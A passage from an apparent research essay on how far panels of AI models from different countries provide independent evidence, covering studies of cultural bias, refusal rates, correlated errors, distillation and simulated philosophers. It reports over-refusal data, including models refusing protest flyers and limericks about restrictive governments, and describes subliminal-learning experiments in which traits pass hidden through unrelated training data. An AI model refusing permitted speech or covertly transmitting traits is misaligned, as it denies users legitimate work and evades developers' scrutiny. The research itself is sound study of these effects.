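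The advice was more individualist than the survey figures by 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the models were less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training text. All three models strongly favoured personal choice in dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but they were slightly more deferential than the survey figures when a user wanted to challenge a manager.

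The size of these gaps is uncertain because the survey figures are a rough standard. For example, the standard for advice about an arranged marriage is the country's attitude to divorce. Some countries also have a figure of exactly 1 or 5 on a question, which Jeripity Venkata describes as the ends of the answer scale. A national average could reach either end only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer, so the figures more likely show each country's position relative to others.

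Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem, because the same survey figures applied to all three. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by 0.03 points, so comparing their averages would reveal no sign of a developer's influence. Adding Gemini would reveal a difference, but a researcher who trusted the majority would suspect Gemini, even though its advice was closest to the surveys.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also differ in how they respond to language, despite their nearly equal averages. When the user's country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Comparing models across languages could therefore find imprints that comparing their averages would miss.

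The audit tested no Chinese models, so it can't show that they give equally individualist advice. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier benchmark in which American models were less collectivist than Chinese ones. Another weakness is that the judges may share the bias they were scoring.

### Requests to gain or take power

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models, expecting models to be more likely to favour their developer's country when a request set it against a rival. They wrote 576 requests from people who wanted to change who holds power. In some, the user would gain power at nobody's expense. In others, someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, or the user would take it from them. For example, one user wants to become the only officer who sets an archive's licensing terms, which contributors currently vote on. Another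 192 requests shifted no power but gave models other reasons to refuse, such as dark content in fiction.

The researchers assigned nationalities to the user and the other party, then swapped them. For example, an American user might want to take power from a Chinese group, or a Chinese user might want to take power from an American group. They did the same with allies of the two countries. If models favoured their developer's country, American models would refuse more often when the US side stood to lose power, and Chinese models would refuse more often when China's side did.

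American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction for every type of request. When the user wanted someone else to lose power but didn't want to gain any themselves, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if the losing party was on the US side. When the user wanted to take the power, the odds were 12% lower, though this difference was not statistically significant.

This nationality bias is small. Swapping the sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. A study of 24 models could also miss a modest difference between American and Chinese models. The countries aligned with China were poorer and less democratic than those aligned with the United States, so the models may have responded to those traits rather than to the alliances. All the models answered with reasoning switched off, which may have affected the result.

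The models shared a much larger bias against AI agents. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese models. Models from both countries could therefore be more likely to refuse an AI delegate that asks for help winning influence for its client.

Each model refused more often in some languages than in others, but those languages varied by model, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. Comparing the models would therefore reveal their language biases but not their shared bias against AI agents.

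*PowerBench* also suggests that a shared bias need not favour the United States. When a request would take power from someone, the models it tested were least protective of American parties. In Haslett and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models gave answers that resembled Americans'.

### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that some American and Chinese models refuse to criticise governments more often when those governments restrict criticism, while other models lack this bias. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. Five of the places tested enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do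 not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The table gives the percentages for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
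| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

A panel of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would show almost no difference between the American and Chinese models. A researcher might conclude that neither country's developers had made their models reluctant to criticise repressive governments. Adding either Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash would expose the reluctance, even though Gemini 3 Flash comes from the same developer as Gemini 3 Pro.

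Some models cited local law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, saying it could not violate the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Others cited a general rule that they applied inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, saying at least once that it could not criticise any political leader.

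Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the gap. The Board sent its requests from Australia and argues that the models extended foreign restrictions to a country where the speech is legal. But the Board began its request for a flyer by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might face arrest. This explanation works less well for the limericks, which most models also refused more often for restrictive places. The Board could not determine the cause.

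When the same study asked models for opinions, it found what looks like the developer's influence. The models had to say whether a leader or government was doing a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. Among answers about China that took a position, 100% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 84% of DeepSeek-R1's were favourable to the authorities, compared with 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 2% of Grok 4 Fast's. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it was not this favourable to every restrictive government.

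Comparing how these models speak for a Chinese dissident would probably detect DeepSeek's favourable view of the authorities, but could easily miss a reluctance to write the dissident's protest flyer, because Claude, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama share that reluctance.

### Whether more capable models become more alike

Shared biases could become more common as models improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They used the choices to estimate how much each model values each outcome. In their statistical model, the value of outcome x varies around an average μ_x with variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

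P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as μ_x pulls ahead.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the lists of values from every pair of models. The lists were more alike for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and this held across model families. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they did not test this.

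Some of the convergence may occur only because stronger models answer more consistently. Suppose two weak models have identical values, but half of the variation in their measured values is noise. The correlation between their measured values would be about 0.5. For two stronger models with those same values and only 10% noise, it would be about 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues did find that more capable models chose more consistently. Some of the agreement is also harmless, because any sensible adviser would make some of the same choices, such as preferring a kayak to an asteroid.

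In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model has one stable set of values. They repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Llama models, France's Mistral Small 4 and China's Qwen3. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task.

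The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 61% of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Relative values were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their values was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For example, for six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article.

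These results are a good reason not to generalise from a test in one setting, but they don't show that the models differ from one another. A second experiment suggests that their biases can shift in the same direction. The models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had cooler people or a more interesting culture. All five became more favourable to the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, when writing a video script, and more favourable to the Global North with no writing task. On the subjective questions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen all favoured the Global South, so the developer's country did not predict which way a model leaned.

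A researcher who gave a panel of models a questionnaire and then a writing task might see every model's answers change between the two, but find little difference between the models on either one.

### A shared error about the Confucian view

Suppose two American and two Chinese models rate how much weight the Confucian view gives to reducing wild animal suffering. As before, assume that any answer from 20 to 60 is a reasonable reading of the tradition. The models also answer with no assigned view. The results below are invented.

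| Model | No assigned view | Confucian view |
|---|---|---|
| First American model | 82 | 75 |
| Second American model | 79 | 74 |
| First Chinese model | 80 | 73 |
| Second Chinese model | 81 | 76 |

The American models and the Chinese models each average 74.5 for the Confucian view, and no two models differ by more than 3 points. The test would therefore detect no value leakage, even though every model overstates the weight by at least 13 points.

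Each model's Confucian answer is close to its default answer, but this match alone is ambiguous. In Haslett and colleagues' experiment, assigning models a Chinese nationality moved their answers only slightly towards those of Chinese people, which makes a shared bias more plausible.

That evidence is indirect, because neither of their surveys asked about wild animals and most people in China today would not speak as strict Confucians. But a strong emphasis on care could lead every model to exaggerate a Confucian's concern for animals. In the dilemma of the eldest child, the individualism found in Jeripity Venkata's audit could lead every model to understate what a Confucian thinks the child owes to ageing parents.

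Chinese models may know the Confucian tradition better. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models generally beat American models on questions about Chinese culture, including history, literature and poetry. If they used this knowledge when speaking as Confucians, their answers might differ from the American models' answers and alert the researcher. But even a model that knows the classics well may give its default answer when the classics don't settle a question. Answers from Confucian scholars could expose the error, but scholars simulated by the same models might repeat it.

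## How much independent evidence a panel of models provides

The four models in the last example agreed about the Confucian view, but they provided little more evidence than one would have, because all four made the same mistake. Real models usually share only some of their mistakes. These shared mistakes reduce the panel's effective number, which is the number of fully independent models that would be as informative as the panel.

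### The effective number of models

Suppose n models answer many questions, and each model's errors have a variance of σ². Let r be the average correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ² on average, divided by n²:

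variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people on one street gives a pollster less information than interviewing ten people across the country. Eight models with r = 0.6 count as 8/5.2, or about 1.5, independent models. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is about 1.7 here, so even a hundred such models would count as fewer than two independent ones.

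| Average correlation r | 2 models | 8 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If two models tend to err in opposite directions, r is negative and the pair provides more evidence than two independent models. At r = −0.5, it provides as much as four, because the errors partly cancel. American and Chinese models may come close to this on Chinese politics, but the same models could have a high r on wild animals. So the effective number depends on the subject as well as the panel.

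A comparison can still reveal developer imprints when r is high, because the subtraction cancels the errors that the models share. A high r matters when a researcher treats the models' agreement as evidence that they are right.

### What averaging removes

Suppose all the models in a panel share an error of 8 points, and each also has its own imprint. The imprints average zero across developers and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error of the average of n models (the root mean square) is then

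√(8² + 10²/n).

The error in the panel's average is 12.8 points with one model, 9.4 with four and 8.7 with eight. It never falls below 8, because averaging shrinks the imprints but not the shared error.

Suppose the shared error in the example is 8 points too high on some questions and 8 too low on others. It then contributes 64 of the total variance of 164, so r = 64/164, or 0.39. Under the formula, eight such models are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, which matches the fall in variance from 164 to 76.5 when the eight are averaged.

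A panel can provide less independent evidence than its effective number implies, because a correlation ignores errors that are the same on every question. Suppose the only error eight models share is that they all rate concern for animals 8 points too high on every question. Then r would be 0 and the panel would count as eight independent models, although all eight are wrong in the same direction.

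### Measurements on questions with known answers

Calculating r requires knowing each model's errors, and therefore the correct answers. Researchers have mostly measured it on tasks with an answer key, which moral questions lack.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, the same as in the averaging example. The nine models therefore provide as much evidence as 2.2 independent models, and adding more equally correlated models could not raise that number above 2.6.

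The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where models with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number was still only 2.7. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

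Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did not make the panel more independent, since removing it slightly raised the effective number of independent models.

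The strongest models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent models. The correlation was also high when the models failed more often. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, they were right only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60.

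Ignoring these correlations can produce false confidence. In another test, ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) voted on 100 pairs of responses, giving 1,000 votes. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one category of questions. A significance test that treated each vote as a separate observation found a difference between the two sets of responses in 79% of the samples. A test that treated each pair as one observation found a difference in 52%. Similarly, someone who puts 100 Kantian questions to eight models has 800 answers but far fewer independent observations.

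Researchers without an answer key may use the correlation between models' answers instead of their errors, but this can understate how much independent evidence the models provide, because models also agree when they are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses this method for five models that judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. It reports a correlation of 0.52 and concludes that the five are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The same method would count five perfect models as one, because they would always agree. A strong correlation between two models' Kantian answers could likewise come from a shared error or a shared understanding of Kant.

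### The same wrong answers

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models and three datasets. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

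The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of r, which also depends on how often one model fails where the other succeeds. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, r is 0 and both are wrong on 4% of questions. They might still give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, because one wrong option is usually more plausible than the others. If r were 0.6, both would be wrong on 13.6% of questions, and they could still give the same wrong answer on 60% of them.

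The third dataset does give a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. They subtracted their own rating from each model's and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If it were the same across all twenty models, they would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. The 0.65 could be an overestimate, because if the researchers rated a résumé too low, every model would appear to have rated it too high, which would raise the correlation.

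More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. In the 71-model data, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were one of the closest matches, giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

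Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options. They would both be right 64% of the time by chance and would choose the same wrong answer 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

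Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Comparing across developers excludes closely related models from the same company, but not models trained on a rival's outputs.

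Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar values, which fits this pattern, although values can't be scored against an answer key. If the trend extends to represented views, a panel of the most capable models will describe each view more knowledgeably but provide less independent evidence about it.

### Questions with many right answers

Models also tend to give the same answer when many answers would be correct. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", running each prompt up to eight times per model. For the tree prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". When the prompt was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

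Parikh scores a model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the other models. An answer that makes up a share p of the others' answers scores −log₂ p bits, so a share of one half scores 1 bit and a share of one quarter scores 2. The 53 models from leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits, which corresponds to a share of about 34%, and the 27 from Chinese developers averaged 1.59 bits, or about 33%.

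The similar scores suggest that the Chinese models and the others mostly favour the same words. Two groups that prefer different answers can also have similar scores, but that is unlikely here because the Chinese models are a minority. If all of them gave one answer and every other model gave another, the Chinese models would score about 2 bits and the others about 0.4.

People's answers were more varied. In 20 categories that psychologists had also tested on people, the most common answer made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers but 36% of people's first answers. Oranges were 14% of people's first answers for a fruit and only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students around 2004. They also listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word. Nationality mattered for one question, as 66% of the students chose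 the United States when asked to name a country, which the models almost never did.

No tree is a wrong answer, so researchers can't calculate r from the census. In a comparison of moral views, the census most resembles a question that the view leaves open. If any Confucian weight from 20 to 60 is reasonable, independent delegates should give answers across that range. Models with the same habits might all answer 50, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for evidence that the tradition settles the question.

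Some developer imprints remained. When models did not give the most common answer, those from the same family gave the same rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, argued more broadly that models have converged so far in their longer answers that they could narrow human creativity. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times to write a metaphor involving time. The paper reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also converted responses to many prompts into lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt scored above 0.8.

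Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the baseline. The original paper compared these pairs with responses to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11 because their topics differ. A better baseline is two responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

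The description of two clusters is also inaccurate. The original researchers supplied responses from 43 models, and 90% of those responses compared time to a river. Only 3% used a weaving metaphor, and the rest were spread over many less common comparisons.

Part of the original claim still holds. Pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and a single metaphor, time as a river, dominated. But nobody had collected a comparable set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore leave open whether models' answers vary less than people's on such tasks. The census matches single words exactly, which avoids the problem with measuring similarity, and it has a human comparison, but it covers much simpler answers.

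### Shared text and similar post-training

Developers in different countries collect much of their pretraining text from the same web. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether shared tendencies come from pretraining. They gave a Llama base model a small amount of post-training, using 950 ordinary examples and 30 examples of metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. The trained model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, which suggests that the preferences came from pretraining.

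Fortier and colleagues then added one new metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. The model did not adopt unlikely comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. It learned an unlikely comparison only when the data included it about five to seven times. The researchers conclude that this stage of post-training reveals and strengthens existing tendencies but does not introduce new ones, although their results show that it can when examples are repeated enough.

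Parikh found a similar pattern in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer publishes versions from every stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer in the census rose from 23% for the base model to 54% after training on example conversations, and hardly changed after that. Part of this increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model already preferred the most common answer to the other popular ones in 68% of categories.

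If moral answers work the same way, developers who train their models separately could strengthen the same tendencies, which the models learned from the same web text. This might contribute to the American lean that models from both countries show in surveys. This process can't fully explain how models acquire values, since Bladon and Bent found a strong preference for China in the post-trained Qwen but not in its base model.

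Post-training does not always make models' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with reinforcement learning on preferences, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The experiment's small size limits what it can show about commercial post-training, which uses far more data and several stages.

### Distillation between developers

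Distillation can spread a bias from one developer's model to another's. If model B's developer trains it on model A's answers, A and B may differ less, and comparing them is then less likely to reveal the values that A's developer chose.

Some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American models. When DeepSeek published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025, it responded to suspicions that it had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from them, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that included text written by other companies' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

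These statements come from competitors with an interest in the outcome. Even if Anthropic's count of the exchanges is right, it doesn't show how much they changed the finished models, or whether they changed the models' values as well as their skills. DeepSeek's acknowledgement describes how rivals' outputs can enter training data without deliberate copying. As AI-written text makes up more of the web, any developer who gathers new pretraining data will collect some of these outputs.

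### Subliminal learning

A model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original 2025 experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose owls.

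Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher will, under certain conditions, move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about. If a shared base were always required, hidden traits could pass between models like Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, which share one, but not between Claude and a Chinese model with its own base.

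Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used the small base models Pythia and OLMo, which let them vary the starting weights and pretraining data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase when this happened.

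| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

The effect between unrelated models is real but usually small. The strongest Pythia results also came after long training that damaged the student models' general language ability.

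Other experiments also found little or no transfer between base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between larger OLMo and Qwen models. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between base models.

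Feng and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on how the student is trained, even when both models share a base. A student chose cats 3% of the time after training that could adjust all its weights, but 87% of the time when training on the same data could change it only in a very restricted way. Finding no transfer under one training method therefore doesn't rule it out under another.

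Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way. The probabilities carry far more information than written answers, and can include probabilities for animal names that never appear in the text. A company that can only buy a rival's written answers usually cannot use this method.

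All these experiments concern simple preferences, mostly for animals, and their results may not hold for moral values. Distillation between companies also doesn't depend on hidden signals, since Claude's advice about family duties would contain its views openly in the text used to train another model. Subliminal learning matters most for models with a shared base, where a developer who filters such views out of the training text might still pass some of them on.

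### Choosing a more independent panel

The first step is to look for models that share a base model or are linked by distillation, and to count closely related models as little more than one. An average correlation can hide such a group. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

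Adding weaker models can make a panel's evidence more independent, because their errors are less like those of the strongest models. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of a leading commercial model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

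Replacing a strong model with a weaker one can make a panel's average less accurate, even if the two models' errors are less correlated, because weaker models make larger or more frequent errors. Suppose two strong models have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6. Their average has a typical error of 8.9 points. If a weaker model replaces one of them, and its errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.07 with the remaining model's, the typical error rises to 9.3 points. Weighting the strong model at 70% and the weaker one at 30% lowers it to 8.6. Even without this weighting, the weaker model is useful for finding shared biases, since it is more likely than a second strong model to disagree when the first is wrong, though the researcher then has to find out which of them is right.

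Models that give unusual answers are not always independent. WizardLM-2, for example, scored 3.04 bits in the census, about twice the average for American models. When Parikh reduced the randomness of its answers, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all the models. Its most frequent answers were the same as the other models', but it gave less common ones more often. A researcher choosing models for variety should therefore compare their most frequent answers.

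Changing the prompt seems to add very little independent evidence. The effective number of Kohli's panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the wording, the order of the options or the randomness of the answers changed. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. In the census, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. Running a panel both with and without reasoning would show whether some of its agreement depends on this setting.

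Researchers should also choose models to suit the view being studied. For Kantian views on wild animals, a model trained mostly on older philosophical texts might add more independent evidence than another general-purpose assistant from a different country, although none of these studies tested such a model.

Finally, a researcher can estimate r by asking questions about the view that have known answers. For a Kantian persona, the researcher could ask what Kant wrote about lying or duties regarding animals. In Kohli's study, the effective number settled after about 200 questions. This estimate of r would be only a rough guide for questions that Kant never addressed, because the models may share more of their errors on them.

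## Checking the panel against people and other outside references

Questions about what Kant wrote have known answers, but a model's values are most likely to leak into its account of his view on questions his texts don't address. For those questions, the closest substitute for known answers is a survey of people who hold the view. A researcher can compare the models' answers with the survey to estimate the bias the models share.

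### Estimating the shared bias and the imprints

Suppose 50 Kantian philosophers say how much weight their view gives to reducing wild animal suffering, and their answers average 20. Four models from different developers answer the same question from a Kantian's point of view, enough times that noise no longer matters.

| Model | Answer | Error | Departure from the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
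| A | 60 | +40 | +10 |
| B | 55 | +35 | +5 |
| C | 50 | +30 | 0 |
| D | 35 | +15 | −15 |
| Average | 50 | +30 | 0 |

Each error is the sum of the shared bias and that model's developer imprint. If the imprints roughly cancel across developers, the average error, 30, is an estimate of the shared bias, and the last column gives estimates of the imprints.

The estimate of 30 is uncertain because the four imprints may not cancel out. Their spread gives the estimate a standard error of 5.4 points. If the philosophers' answers have a standard deviation of 25, their average has a standard error of 3.5, and the combined standard error is 6.4.

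An unrepresentative survey is a greater danger. Suppose Kantians in general would say 30, but the survey reached ones who say 20. If the true shared bias is 20, the survey would put the estimate off by 10. The estimated imprints would not change, because the mistake affects every model's error equally. A poor reference therefore distorts only the estimate of shared bias, which comparing the models could not supply. Haslett and colleagues' American and Chinese participants served as a human reference of this kind.

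### Simulated philosophers

Models can match people's average answers while losing the variety of opinion behind them. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared models with 277 professional philosophers who had posted their positions online, using 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey. The survey asks philosophers about topics such as free will, God and capital punishment. Each model answered as one philosopher at a time, working from a profile that gave the person's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not their opinions.

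The table shows how much the answers to a question varied on average, on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The last column gives the strongest correlation between any professional detail and any philosophical position.

| Source of answers | Variance | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
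| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models share this bias, so it could easily go undetected even in a varied panel. GPT-5.1, Mistral and Qwen come from three countries, but their variances differ by only 0.003.

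The models also overstated how much specialists agree with one another. In all seven, specialists in ancient philosophy were more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian account of practical reason, by 69 percentage points on average. Among the 277 real philosophers the gap was 2 points, but that sample had fewer than five such specialists. Shi and Haupt therefore checked the full 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers and found a gap of 26 points, so the tendency is real but the models exaggerated it.

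In another case, the full survey found no significant tendency for philosophers of biology to think that personal identity is biological, but four models produced an average gap of 43 points. They may have matched the word "biology" in the profile to "biological" in the answer. The models were right that philosophers of religion are more likely to accept theism. In the full survey, 78% of them do, 61 points more than other philosophers.

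Some of the variety is lost because Shi and Haupt used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a position, a model that correctly assigns acceptance a 60% probability will show all of them accepting it. Greedy decoding also exaggerates differences between groups. If 55% of specialists and 45% of other philosophers accept a position, the model will show every specialist accepting it and nobody else. Sampling many answers per profile might restore some of the disagreement, and Shi and Haupt list this as future work. Greedy decoding is a less convincing explanation where the real groups hardly differ.

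The philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions on average, which further limits the comparison. If people with firm views were more likely to answer, the philosophers' positions would look more varied than the profession's opinions are. Shi and Haupt assume that whether a philosopher skips a question doesn't depend on their position. They leave a comparison with individual answers from the full survey for future work, so the check against 1,785 people supports the findings about specialists but not those about variance.

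The missing answers most weaken another finding, that correlations between questions in the models' answers barely resemble those in the philosophers' answers. If philosophers skipped questions independently, only about 10 of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19²). Correlations from 10 people are so noisy that even a perfect simulation would match them poorly.

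Shi and Haupt also fine-tuned Llama on 3,434 survey answers, rewarding each philosopher's actual position over its opposite. The overall distribution of correlations between questions moved much closer to the human one, and typical errors in applied ethics fell from 0.54 to 0.25. But variance fell by a third, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer. Training on adherents' answers may therefore make a model better at stating a view's typical position but worse at showing where adherents disagree.

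### Similar averages with less spread

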